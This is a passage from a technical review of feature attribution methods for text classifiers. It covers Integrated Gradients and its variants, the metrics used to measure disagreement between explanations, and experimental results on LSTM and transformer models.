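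The sigmoid also saturates, which makes the gradients of a confident prediction tiny. The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit times $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a logit of 0 and about 0.0025 at a logit of 6. Since this factor is the same for every word, it doesn't change how Gradient or Gradient × Input ranks the words. Redundancy between words can change the ranking because it flattens the output for some words but not others.

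### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to deal with saturation. Instead of measuring the slope only at the finished text, it starts from a baseline $e'$, moves to the real embeddings $e$ in a straight line, and accumulates the slope on the way. For number *j* in the embedding of token *t*,

$$\text{IG}_{t,j} = (e_{t,j} - e'_{t,j}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(e' + \alpha\,(e - e')\big)}{\partial e_{t,j}}\, d\alpha$$

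where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the text. The token's score is normally the sum over *j*.

With the empty text as the baseline for the review, all three numbers rise together from 0 to 1. At the point $\alpha$, the derivative for "superb" is $1 - \alpha$. It falls from 1, when there is no praise yet, to 0 at the full review, so its average is 0.5 and "superb" gets 0.5. "Moving" also gets 0.5. The derivative for "film" stays at 0.1, so "film" gets 0.1 and drops to last place.

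Software replaces the integral with an average over *m* points on the line, each needing a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the error within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. With their formula and 20 points, the praise words in the review get 0.475 each. With one point, the formula uses only the gradient at the text itself, so a zero baseline gives Gradient × Input. More points don't always help. When Bastings and colleagues used a zero baseline on BERT, Integrated Gradients with 100 or 1,000 points found planted tokens at the same rate as Gradient × Input.

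The method's main selling point is completeness. The scores add up to the difference between the output on the text and the output on the baseline:

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{j} \text{IG}_{t,j} = f(e) - f(e')$$

This follows from basic calculus. Along the line, the output depends only on $\alpha$. Its slope at each point is the sum, over all the numbers in all the embeddings, of the output's derivative with respect to that number times the number's total change along the line. Integrating the slope from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ gives the total change in the output, and splitting the sum by token gives the scores.

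Completeness puts the scores in the same units as the model's output, so a score of 0.5 stands for half a point of output. The length of a gradient vector has no such interpretation. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of the scores. Users can also check the calculation by adding up the scores, and increase *m* if the total is off. With 20 points, the review's scores add up to 1.05 instead of 1.1, which is about 4.5% short. Both the interpretation and the check require summing over the embedding dimensions, because taking the norm of each token's vector loses the signs and the total.

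Completeness still allows the total to be divided in different ways. Sundararajan and colleagues show that scores are complete for every path on which each number moves from its baseline to its final value without reversing. For instance, if "superb" rises to 1 before "moving" starts, "superb" gets the whole point for praise. They also prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values.

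The scores for the review are also its Shapley values, which KernelSHAP gives. Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP both divide a product like $x_1x_2$ equally between its words, so they agree on any formula made of such products when every word goes from 0 to 1. They can differ on other functions, such as $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of two numbers. If the input is $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$ and the baseline is zero, $x_1$ is always the smaller along the straight line from baseline to input. Integrated Gradients therefore gives $x_1$ all the credit, while the Shapley values are one half each. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer.

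### Points on the path that are not words

Integrated Gradients collects gradients at points along a straight line from a baseline, such as the zero vector, to a word's embedding. Word embeddings are separate points in a space of several hundred dimensions, so the points between the zero vector and the embedding of "superb" don't correspond to any word. The classifier wasn't trained on such inputs, so its behavior there may be unreliable. The baseline may itself be such an input. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the zero vector isn't a valid text but defend its use, arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with embeddings close to zero.

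SmoothGrad's noise also moves the embeddings to points that match no word in the vocabulary. Han and colleagues call methods based on continuous noise invalid for discrete inputs. Their objection applies to all four gradient methods if the input is a string of words, but not if it is the list of embeddings, and it is debatable which of the two counts as the input.

*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) replaces the straight path with a crooked one whose points lie close to real words. The method starts at the word and picks an anchor from its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary. It then adjusts the anchor's numbers where necessary, so that each one lies between the word's value and the baseline's, and repeats the search from the anchor. The scores are still complete.

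The new path did better than the straight path in eight of the nine combinations of three transformers and three sets of film reviews. For DistilBERT on short reviews, the average distance from a path point to the nearest word fell from 0.344 to 0.227. Replacing the highest-scoring 20% of words with padding lowered the log-probability of the predicted class by 1.26, compared with 0.95 for ordinary Integrated Gradients, so the words that scored highest under the new method had more effect on the classifier.

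It's less clear that closeness to real words explains the gain. Across the nine combinations, the correlation between the distance and this measure of quality ranged from −0.68 to 1.00. On longer reviews, picking the anchors at random from the whole vocabulary produced most of the gain, with a drop of 0.83, compared with 0.45 for the straight path and 0.88 for the best version of the method. Even when each point is near a real word, the text in between may be gibberish if every word in a review moves through its own neighbours at once. Sanyal and Ren say the choice of points should take the meaning of the altered sentence into account, which their method doesn't strongly enforce. The crooked path also lacks the guarantee of equal treatment, which only the straight path has.

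*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) stays closer to the original Integrated Gradients. It takes evenly spaced points on the straight line from the baseline to the word being scored, finds a real word near each point, and adjusts that real word's embedding so that the path still moves steadily from one end to the other.

*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes a different variant, Sequential Integrated Gradients, which moves one word's embedding at a time from that of the mask token to its own and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. This keeps the surrounding text realistic, but it brings saturation back. By completeness, the word's scores must add up to the output on the full text minus the output with that word masked. Two ordinary runs of the classifier would give the same number without gradients. In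 the review, with an embedding of 0 as the mask, "superb" and "moving" would again score 0 and "film" would score 0.1.

Another option is to choose a model that has a meaningful baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients to a diffusion language model, which learns to write by filling in masked tokens. Through this training, the mask embedding comes to represent "no information at this position", unlike a zero vector or a padding token. The paper also describes the path as running through states the model was trained on, which seems too strong. In ordinary masked training a token is either masked or not, so the training covers both ends of the path but never a blend of 40% "superb" and 60% mask. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the activations of a layer inside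 the model instead of the embeddings. Its path starts at the activations without the prompt and ends at those with it. The model produces both ends, but again nothing ensures that it produces the points between them.

Recent papers on large language models differ on whether integrating gradients along a path is worth the extra computation. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that integrating from a zero baseline took about 20 times as much computation and made its token scores worse, which it attributes to points on the path that are unlike anything the model has seen. *GrAInS* had found Integrated Gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried, on both text models and models that also take images. The two results may not contradict each other, since *GrAInS* used the scores to pick tokens for steering a model, not to explain a prediction. *Jacobian Scopes* also reduced each token's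 integrated vector to its L2 norm, so these scores lost their signs and no longer added up to the change in output.

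## How is disagreement measured?

Researchers measure disagreement between two attributions by comparing their highest-scoring words, the order of the words, the signs of the scores or the scores themselves. The same two attributions can agree well by one measure and hardly at all by another. Some of the results are also hard to interpret without knowing how much two random rankings would agree.

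### What data scientists look for

Krishna and colleagues based six common measures of disagreement on interviews with data scientists, 84% of whom had encountered disagreeing explanations in their daily work. Nearly all the interviewees rejected comparing raw scores, so the measures use scores only to determine each feature's rank and sign. The interviewees cared about the top features and about the relative order of features that interested them, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision.

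### The measures on one sentence

Suppose two methods explain why a classifier labeled the sentence "The film was slow but superb and moving" positive. The scores in this example are invented. Each word's rank depends on the absolute value of its score, as in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), so a word that counts strongly against the positive label still ranks high.

| Word | Score, method A | Score, method B | Rank, A | Rank, B |
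|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1 | 2 |
| moving | 0.40 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| slow | −0.30 | 0.20 | 3 | 3 |
| but | −0.05 | 0.01 | 4 | 8 |
| film | 0.04 | 0.05 | 5 | 4 |
| was | 0.03 | 0.02 | 6 | 7 |
| and | 0.02 | 0.03 | 7 | 6 |
| the | 0.01 | 0.04 | 8 | 5 |

Four of the measures look only at the top *k* words. With *k* = 4:

- Feature agreement is the share of the top *k* words that both methods have in common. They share "superb", "moving" and "slow", so it is 3/4.
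- Rank agreement counts only shared words with the same rank. Only "slow" qualifies, which gives 1/4.
- Sign agreement counts only shared words with the same sign. "Superb" and "moving" qualify, which gives 2/4.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same rank and the same sign. No word has both, so it is 0.

The other two measures compare the order of a whole set of words. Krishna and colleagues designed them for features that the user picks out, but for text they applied them to every word. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of word *i*, and there are *n* words without ties, then

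$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 30}{8 \times 63} = 0.64$$

Pairwise rank agreement is the share of word pairs that both methods put in the same order. Eight words make 28 pairs, and the methods agree on 20 of them, so their pairwise rank agreement is 0.71.

Kendall's tau, which Jain and Wallace used for attention and Neely and colleagues used for attribution methods, subtracts the pairs in opposite order from the pairs in the same order and divides by the number of pairs:

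$$\tau = \frac{20 - 8}{28} = 0.43$$

Without ties, tau is twice the pairwise rank agreement minus one, so the two measures contain the same information. However, a pairwise agreement of 0.71 can look stronger than the equivalent tau of about 0.43.

### What chance alone would give

Krishna and colleagues set *k* to 11 for news texts, a quarter of their average length. If two methods ranked the words of a 44-word text at random, each word in one method's top 11 would have an 11 in 44 chance of being in the other's. The methods would share 2.75 top words on average, a feature agreement of 25%. Kuncheva works out the general case in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*: two random sets of *k* items out of *n* share $k^2/n$ items on average.

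Rank agreement has a much lower chance level. The probability that both methods put the same word at a given position by chance is 1 in 44, so the expected rank agreement is about 2% for any *k*. If signs are also random, with plus and minus equally likely, the two signed measures have half the chance level of the unsigned ones.

| Measure | Example | Chance, 8 words, *k* = 4 | Chance, 44 words, *k* = 11 |
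|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Rank agreement | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Sign agreement | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Rank correlation | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |

On the longer text, a feature agreement of 0.30 would be barely better than chance, while a rank agreement of 0.10 would be more than four times the chance level. Anyone who reads both as percentages of agreement will wrongly conclude that the 0.30 is the stronger result. Chance agreement also varies a lot on a single short text. Two random rankings of eight words share at least three of their top four about 24% of the time, so the 0.75 in the example is weak evidence that the methods agree more than they would by chance.

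Two methods can also beat chance just because both favor content words. Suppose half of the 44 words are content words, and both methods always rank them above words like "the" and "of". Even if each method orders the content words at random, the two will share 50% of their top 11 on average, which is twice the chance level.

### How *k* changes the answer

The chance level of feature agreement is $k/n$, so it rises steadily with *k* and reaches 1 when both lists include every word in the text. Once *k* exceeds $n/2$, the lists must overlap, because two sets of *k* words out of *n* have at least $2k - n$ words in common.

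Kuncheva's remedy is to subtract the expected overlap. She was comparing runs of a procedure that selects inputs for a classifier, but the arithmetic is the same. If *m* is the number of shared words, her index is

$$I = \frac{m - k^2/n}{k - k^2/n}$$

It is 1 for identical sets and averages zero for random ones. This is what happens to the example as *k* grows:

| *k* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
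|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Feature agreement | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Kuncheva's index | −0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.47 | −0.33 | −0.14 | undefined |

At *k* = 7, feature agreement is 0.86, the lowest possible value even though it looks high, because two sets of seven words chosen from eight must share at least six. The index is negative at this *k*. Feature agreement rises from 0 at *k* = 1 to 1 at *k* = 2 because the methods rank the same two words highest, "superb" and "moving", but in opposite order.

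A fixed *k* also makes the chance level higher for short texts than for long ones. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, worked with sentence pairs of 5 to 113 tokens. With *k* = 4, the chance level is 80% for the shortest pair and under 4% for the longest. They call this sentence length bias, and propose their own measure, agreement@k, and a rule that picks *k* for each text. Averaging over texts doesn't remove the bias. If half the texts have 22 words and half have 66, the average chance level for *k* = 11 is 33%, whereas a text of the average length, 44 words, has a chance level of 25%.

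A more basic problem is that a fixed cutoff ignores the gaps between scores. Method A's scores drop from 0.30 for "slow" to 0.05 for "but", so a natural top list would have three words. Setting *k* to 4 adds a fourth word that hardly matters, and the methods choose different ones.

Rank agreement tends to fall as *k* rises, while feature agreement tends to rise. Krishna and colleagues found this fall in rank agreement on a table of criminal defendants with seven features. In the example, rank agreement falls from 1/3 at *k* = 3 to 1/8 at *k* = 8, since "slow" remains the only word at the same rank in both lists. If a study reports only one of these measures, its choice can therefore affect whether disagreement seems to shrink or grow with longer lists.

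### Signs that carry no information

Method B has no negative scores. It may have found nothing in the sentence that counts against a positive verdict, or it may be Gradient with the L2 norm, whose scores are lengths and so can't be negative. In the second case, its plus signs for "slow" and "superb" have no meaning, and sign agreement only counts the shared words that have a positive score under method A.

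Explaining the opposite class shows this. If method A is LIME and we explain "negative" instead of "positive", every LIME score changes sign and every norm stays the same. Sign agreement falls from 0.50 to 0.25, while signed rank agreement rises from 0 to 0.25, because "slow" now has a plus in both lists. These measures change even though both explanations still describe the classifier in the same way. When one method gives only magnitudes, it makes sense to drop the sign measures and compare absolute scores.

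### Words that hardly matter

Tau is only 0.43 in the example, although both methods score the same three words far above the rest. Seven of the eight word pairs that the methods rank in opposite order come from the five words with scores of 0.05 or less. If method B ranked those five words in the same order as method A, tau would rise to 0.93, and no score would have to change by more than 0.04.

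Longer texts make this worse. Suppose only five words in a 44-word text matter, and two methods rank those five at the top in the same order. The other 39 words have scores close to zero, so their order is essentially random. Pairs of these words make up 741 of the 946 pairs, so tau will average about 0.22, which suggests little agreement even though the methods agree on every word that matters. Spearman's coefficient has the same weakness because it also gives every rank equal weight.

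One way out is to keep ranks but give the top of the list more weight. Rank-biased overlap takes the feature agreement at every depth from 1 to *n* and averages these figures with weights that shrink by a factor *p* at each step. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, use a version in which identical rankings score exactly 1:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{n} p^{\,d-1} A_d + p^n$$

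where $A_d$ is the feature agreement at $k = d$. This removes the need to choose *k*, but someone still has to choose *p*. The example scores 0.47 with *p* = 0.5, which puts half of the weight on the first word, and 0.84 with *p* = 0.9.

The spread between measures can be just as large on real explanations. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, show two LIME explanations of a patient's description of heartburn, before and after small changes such as "vomit" to "puked". "Heartburn" comes first in both. The similarity of the two lists is 0.90 by a weighted measure of overlap, 0.69 to 0.75 by rank-biased overlap, 0.50 by a measure based on Spearman's, and 0.10 by one that the paper labels Kendall's tau. (The formula given for that last one counts the positions at which the two lists have different words, so it is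 closer to rank agreement than to tau as defined above. Two papers can report "Kendall" and mean different things.)

### Comparing the scores themselves

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, argue for giving up ranks altogether. Their example is the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." One method scores the first six words from 0.01 up to 0.06 and "great" at 1.00, while the other scores the six from 0.06 down to 0.01 and "great" at 0.80. Kendall's tau is −0.43, which suggests that the methods contradict each other. Any reader would say that they agree. Jukić and colleagues recommend Pearson's *r*, which measures how closely the scores of one method follow a straight-line function of the other's:

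$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are word *i*'s two scores, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the averages. For the Rashomon sentence, *r* is 0.99. For the film sentence, it is 0.94 on absolute scores, and reordering method B's five weakest words to match method A's leaves it at 0.94. Pearson's *r* also partly addresses the interviewees' objection to raw scores, because multiplying all of a method's scores by a positive constant doesn't change *r*.

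This is a good argument against tau, but it is less clear that *r* is the right replacement. Jukić and colleagues also point out that *r* was higher than tau in their experiments. The two are on different scales, so a higher *r* is not evidence that it is the better measure. For data that follow a two-dimensional normal distribution, an *r* of 0.50 corresponds to a tau of 0.33, even when there are no weak words.

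A few large scores can also dominate *r*. Suppose two methods both give "superb" a score of 1.0 in a 44-word review. One gives 0.2 to "slow", the other gives 0.2 to "film", and all other scores are zero. Then *r* is 0.96, although the methods disagree about which word is second most important. *r* also ignores any constant added to all of a method's scores. If method A gave "slow" a score of −0.30, adding 0.30 to all its scores would change "slow" from evidence of a negative review to a word of no importance, but *r* with method B would stay the same.

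Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between scores, changes when a constant is added to one method's scores, but it also depends on the scores' units. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) trained 20 LSTMs on news texts, differing only in their starting weights, and ranked ten pairs of attribution methods by similarity for each model. The rankings were more consistent across models when similarity was measured by Euclidean distance than by overlap of the top 11 words. Part of that consistency may come from units. The gradients were small because they were taken of a probability, whereas LIME and KernelSHAP produced distances above 1. A method with large scores will be far from the others on every model, whichever words it scores highest.

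Measures based on scores can also miss changes that a user would notice. Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP on the same model and the same tabular input, such as a credit record, changing only the random sample of data used to fill in missing features. They compared the Euclidean distance between the two sets of scores with a reference level from randomly generated scores, and practically none of the distances exceeded it. Yet for a transformer on one of the credit datasets, the top feature differed in 43% of the comparisons between runs. Unlike the 43%, the reference level depends on an assumed total score to divide among the features, so more distances might have exceeded it under a different assumption.

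Hwang and colleagues suggest that the top features had nearly equal scores, so small fluctuations were enough to reorder them. By the reasoning of Jukić and colleagues, such a swap hardly counts as disagreement. But if an applicant who is refused a loan sees only a ranked list of reasons, the swap changes the main reason, and the applicant can't tell that the first two were almost tied.

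## How much do the methods disagree on real text classifiers?

On a small recurrent classifier, two attribution methods usually agree moderately well on how to rank the words by importance. On a small transformer, their rankings often agree only slightly better than two random rankings would. Experiments also conflict on which methods are most alike. In one, the gradient methods were the most alike, and in another, LIME and a version of SHAP were.

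### Six methods on news texts

Krishna and colleagues compared all six methods on one text classifier. They trained an LSTM on 120,000 items from AG News, a collection of news texts labeled World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology. The model classified 90.67% of the 7,600 test texts correctly. They then explained every test prediction with each method and averaged the agreement between each pair of methods.

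LIME and KernelSHAP each used 500 masks per text, because adding more changed the scores little. Integrated Gradients used 500 points on its path, and SmoothGrad used 500 noisy copies, ten times the recommended number. But 500 masks is less than a quarter of the SHAP library's default for KernelSHAP on a text of 44 words, the average length here.

The gradient methods agreed most with one another. Gradient and Gradient × Input shared 61% of their top 11 words, or six to seven words per text. Random rankings of a 44-word text would share 25%, and correcting for this chance overlap gives a Kuncheva index of 0.48. Integrated Gradients was the least typical of the four gradient methods, but its rank correlation with the other three was still clearly higher than with LIME or KernelSHAP.

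LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were between 0.4 and 0.6, while KernelSHAP's were between 0.2 and 0.4. Sarpong and Commey argue that a gap between Gradient and KernelSHAP is to be expected, because the two methods compute different quantities. LIME's closer agreement with the gradient methods is more surprising, because LIME deletes words and fits a linear model just as KernelSHAP does. KernelSHAP gives more weight to very short fragments, which may explain some of the difference. Sampling error may also contribute, given the modest number of masks.

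Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. Krishna and colleagues read this as disagreement on over 90% of the top features, but that overstates the disagreement, because rank agreement counts a word only if both methods put it in the same position. If two lists of 11 words matched except that one had an extra word at the top, every later word in that list would move down one place. Rank agreement would be 0, even though the lists shared 10 of their 11 words. The overlap figures better reflect what a user looking at highlighted words would notice.

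Krishna and colleagues ran the same comparison on tables and images, and the methods grouped differently each time. On a table of data about criminal defendants, Gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but Gradient and Gradient × Input disagreed strongly. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions and had a rank correlation of 0.90. The gradient methods scored single pixels, and the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. So the agreement among gradient methods on news texts, and the disagreement between LIME and KernelSHAP, don't hold for all kinds of data.

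They also found more disagreement on text than on tables, and suggest that it may increase with the number of features. Part of this difference arises because rankings of more features are less likely to match by chance. With seven features, as in the table of defendants, two random rankings would put the same feature at a given position 14% of the time, compared with 2% for 44 words.

### From a recurrent network to a transformer

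Agreement is much lower on transformers. Neely and colleagues (2021) compared a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads the text in both directions, with DistilBERT on five datasets. SST-2 consists of single sentences from film reviews, and IMDb of longer reviews. For SNLI and MNLI, the classifier decides how two sentences are related, for instance whether one implies the other, and for Quora, whether two questions are duplicates.

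They trained three copies of each model from different random starts and used Captum to explain 500 test texts from each dataset, with 1,000 masks per text for LIME. They tested only two of the six methods from the AG News experiment, LIME and Integrated Gradients. They also tested attention, DeepLIFT and two ways of estimating Shapley values: Grad-SHAP, which builds on Integrated Gradients, and Deep-SHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT.

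The average Kendall's tau between attribution methods was 0.43 on the BiLSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT. These averages exclude attention and the comparison of each SHAP version with the method it builds on. On average, two methods put 71% of word pairs in the same order on the BiLSTM and 55% on DistilBERT, compared with 50% by chance.

On the BiLSTM, LIME and Integrated Gradients had an average tau of 0.39 over the five datasets, which fits the AG News experiment fairly well. LIME's rank correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 there would correspond to a tau of about 0.27 to 0.42 if scores followed a normal distribution.

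The next table shows tau for two pairs of methods on each dataset. DeepLIFT works backwards through the network and doesn't delete words, like the gradient methods, but it isn't a gradient method in the sense used here.

| Dataset | LIME and Integrated Gradients, BiLSTM | LIME and Integrated Gradients, DistilBERT | DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, BiLSTM | DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, DistilBERT |
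|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| SST-2 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| MNLI | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Quora | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| SNLI | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Both pairs of methods agree less on DistilBERT than on the BiLSTM for every dataset. The drop is steep on IMDb, even though the two classifiers are about equally accurate there, at 87% for the BiLSTM and 89% for DistilBERT.

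Tau gives unimportant words as much influence as important ones, so the methods may agree on the words that matter even when tau is low. An example in the 2022 paper by Neely and colleagues supports this. In the sentence "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial", all the methods except Integrated Gradients highlight "technically". The highlighted texts look rather similar, yet the average tau is 0.01.

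But the same paper reports similar results with Pearson's *r*, which depends much less on the order of the weak words. Their order also doesn't explain why agreement is so much higher on the BiLSTM, which classified the same kinds of texts, with just as many weak words.

LIME's sampling is another possible cause. The IMDb reviews in this experiment had up to 240 tokens, so for the longest reviews, 1,000 masks gave LIME only about four samples per score. That would be plenty if the classifier simply added up the contributions of its words. But complicated interactions between words act like noise in LIME's fit, and DistilBERT may have more of them than the BiLSTM. However, LIME's sampling can't explain why agreement between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which use no masks, fell from 0.73 to 0.14 on the same reviews.

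Even closely related methods agreed less on DistilBERT than on the BiLSTM. Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP, a method derived from it, had an average tau of 0.82 on the BiLSTM but only 0.48 on DistilBERT. This makes 0.48 a more realistic benchmark than 1 for unrelated methods on DistilBERT, though 0.11 is still far below it. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which are supposed to estimate the same Shapley values, had a tau of at most 0.18 on DistilBERT.

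Neely and colleagues attribute the difference to the architecture, but their two models differ in other ways too. DistilBERT has more layers, was pretrained on a large amount of general text, and splits words into pieces. Any of these could make the methods diverge. Krishna and colleagues found a compatible pattern in tabular data, where the methods disagreed as much or more on a neural network than on logistic regression, a much simpler model. They suggest that the contributions of features are harder to separate in a more complex model, so the methods are more likely to be wrong in different ways.

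The task also mattered, at least for the BiLSTM, where average agreement with attention included was 0.42 on single texts and 0.23 on pairs. To spot a contradiction between two sentences, a classifier has to compare a word in one with a word in the other, and it is unclear how to divide the credit between them. This problem can also arise in a review with several words of praise, but it arises in nearly every sentence pair. On DistilBERT, agreement was low for both kinds of task.

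### LIME and SHAP as the closest pair

Kamp and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion about which methods are alike. They used e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people have highlighted the words they think justify the label. The sentence pairs have 21 tokens on average, and people highlighted about four of them. Kamp and colleagues trained DistilBERT from ten random starts and kept the model whose attributions differed least from those of the other nine. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.89.

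They compared LIME, Gradient, Gradient × Input, two versions of Integrated Gradients (one without the final multiplication by the input), and Partition SHAP. Partition SHAP estimates Shapley values by masking groups of neighbouring tokens and then splitting the groups, whereas KernelSHAP masks each word independently.

Their measure, agreement@k, starts from the relevance of each token, which is the share of methods that have the token in their top *k*. It then averages the relevance over all the tokens that at least one method selected:

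$$r(w) = \frac{\text{methods with } w \text{ in their top } k}{\text{all methods}}, \qquad \text{agreement@}k = \frac{\sum_w r(w)}{\text{number of tokens with } r(w) > 0}$$

Every method selects *k* tokens, so the relevances always add up to *k*, and Agreement@k is *k* divided by the number of distinct tokens across all the lists. In the 13-token example from the start, the six methods' top-four lists covered 12 tokens, so Agreement@4 would be 4/12, or 0.33.

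The lowest possible agreement@k is 0.5, which occurs when two methods have no top token in common and so select 2*k* different tokens between them. For a pair with 21 tokens and *k* = 4, two random rankings would score 0.56 on average. An agreement@k of 0.6 would therefore mean very little here, whereas a feature agreement of 0.6 would be a strong result.

LIME and Partition SHAP agreed most, and their lead over the other pairs was largest at small *k*. Every pair that included Integrated Gradients or Gradient × Input was among those that agreed least. Gradient fell in between, agreeing more with LIME and Partition SHAP, which use only the model's inputs and outputs, than with Gradient × Input, which uses the same derivatives.

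Kamp and colleagues then replaced the fixed *k* with a dynamic *k*, which depends on the text and the method. They select every token whose score is higher than those of the tokens immediately before and after it and higher than the sentence's average, and *k* is the number of tokens selected.

The rule works well on the invented scores for "The film was slow but superb and moving". If we use absolute scores and add a full stop with a score of zero, both methods have three peaks: "slow", "superb" and "moving". The rule therefore leaves out the unimportant fourth word that each list had at *k* = 4.

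On e-SNLI, the dynamic *k* averaged 4.5 for Partition SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients. Compared with *k* = 4, it improved agreement with the other methods by only 0.02 for Gradient × Input and 0.01 for Integrated Gradients, and it gave no gain over values of *k* above 5. The gain over *k* = 1 was larger, at 0.10 for Gradient × Input.

Longer lists could account for the small gain over *k* = 4. If two methods picked at random from 21 tokens, one picking seven and the other four or five, their expected agreement would be about 0.58, or 0.02 higher than if both picked four. A drawback of the peak rule is that it can select only one word in "truly superb", however high both score. Kamp and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because neighbouring words often belong to the same signal, but it can leave a user unable to tell whether "truly" mattered.

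### Two experiments in conflict

Kamp and colleagues point out that their result contrasts with that of Krishna and colleagues, who had found the gradient methods closest to one another. The experiments differ in nearly every respect that could matter:

| | AG News experiment | e-SNLI experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | LSTM | DistilBERT |
| Task | Topic of one text | Relation between two sentences |
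| Average length | 44 words | 21 tokens |
| SHAP variant | KernelSHAP | Partition SHAP |
| Top words chosen by | Absolute score | Signed score |
| Main value of *k* | 11 | 4, among others |

The model is probably an important reason, because Neely and colleagues saw a similar shift when they changed the model and kept the methods and software the same. On the BiLSTM, Integrated Gradients was closer to DeepLIFT than to LIME on four of the five datasets. On DistilBERT, this was true of only two, and on SST-2 the order reversed, with a tau of 0.29 with LIME and 0.05 with DeepLIFT. Tests with planted tokens by Bastings and colleagues also suggest that the model matters, because Gradient × Input did well on an LSTM but poorly on BERT. If Gradient × Input becomes erratic on transformers, it will disagree with other methods, including other gradient-based ones.

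The task may also have contributed. The e-SNLI experiment uses the same sentence pairs as SNLI, which was the only dataset where Integrated Gradients was closer to LIME than to DeepLIFT even on the BiLSTM. The difference was only 0.02.

The two experiments tested different methods that are both called SHAP, so Partition SHAP's agreement with LIME is no evidence that KernelSHAP would agree with LIME on the same texts. KernelSHAP and LIME agreed very closely on images, but there they probably had far fewer regions to score than a news text has words, so a small sample of masks could cover most of the combinations. KernelSHAP's estimates are likely to be rougher with 44 words and 500 masks.

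The choice of *k* exaggerates the conflict. Krishna and colleagues also tried *k* = 3 and *k* = 7 on the news texts, and the gradient methods' advantage grew with *k*. On e-SNLI, LIME and Partition SHAP had their largest lead at small *k*. In both experiments, then, raising *k* favoured pairs of gradient methods relative to other pairs. But the gradient methods were already closer to one another at *k* = 3 on the news texts, so *k* alone can't reconcile the results.

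Whether the top words are picked by absolute or signed score is easier to overlook. A word that counts strongly against the predicted class ranks high by absolute score but at the bottom by signed score. This choice can change the list for LIME, SHAP, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, but not for a method that reports the length of the gradient. Kamp and colleagues also computed all their explanations with Ferret, a software package for explaining transformers, and packages can differ in how they reduce a gradient vector to one number.

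None of these three experiments cleanly separates the reasons for disagreement. Neely and colleagues changed only the model, but they tested only one surrogate method, so their results can't show whether surrogate methods agree more with each other on a transformer. Neither of the other two experiments shows that one family of methods is more consistent than the other.

### Larger and newer models

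DistilBERT has about 66 million parameters, while language models now used as classifiers often have billions. Researchers have measured agreement on larger models less systematically, usually as a side result.

*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) measures the disagreement most directly. It compares SHAP, LIME, Gradient × Input, occlusion (masking one token at a time) and a method that multiplies attention weights by their gradients. The model is a version of DeBERTa-v3 with about 400 million parameters, and it sorts medical abstracts into five categories without training on the task. It does this by predicting whether an abstract implies a description such as "cardiovascular disorder affecting the heart or blood vessels".

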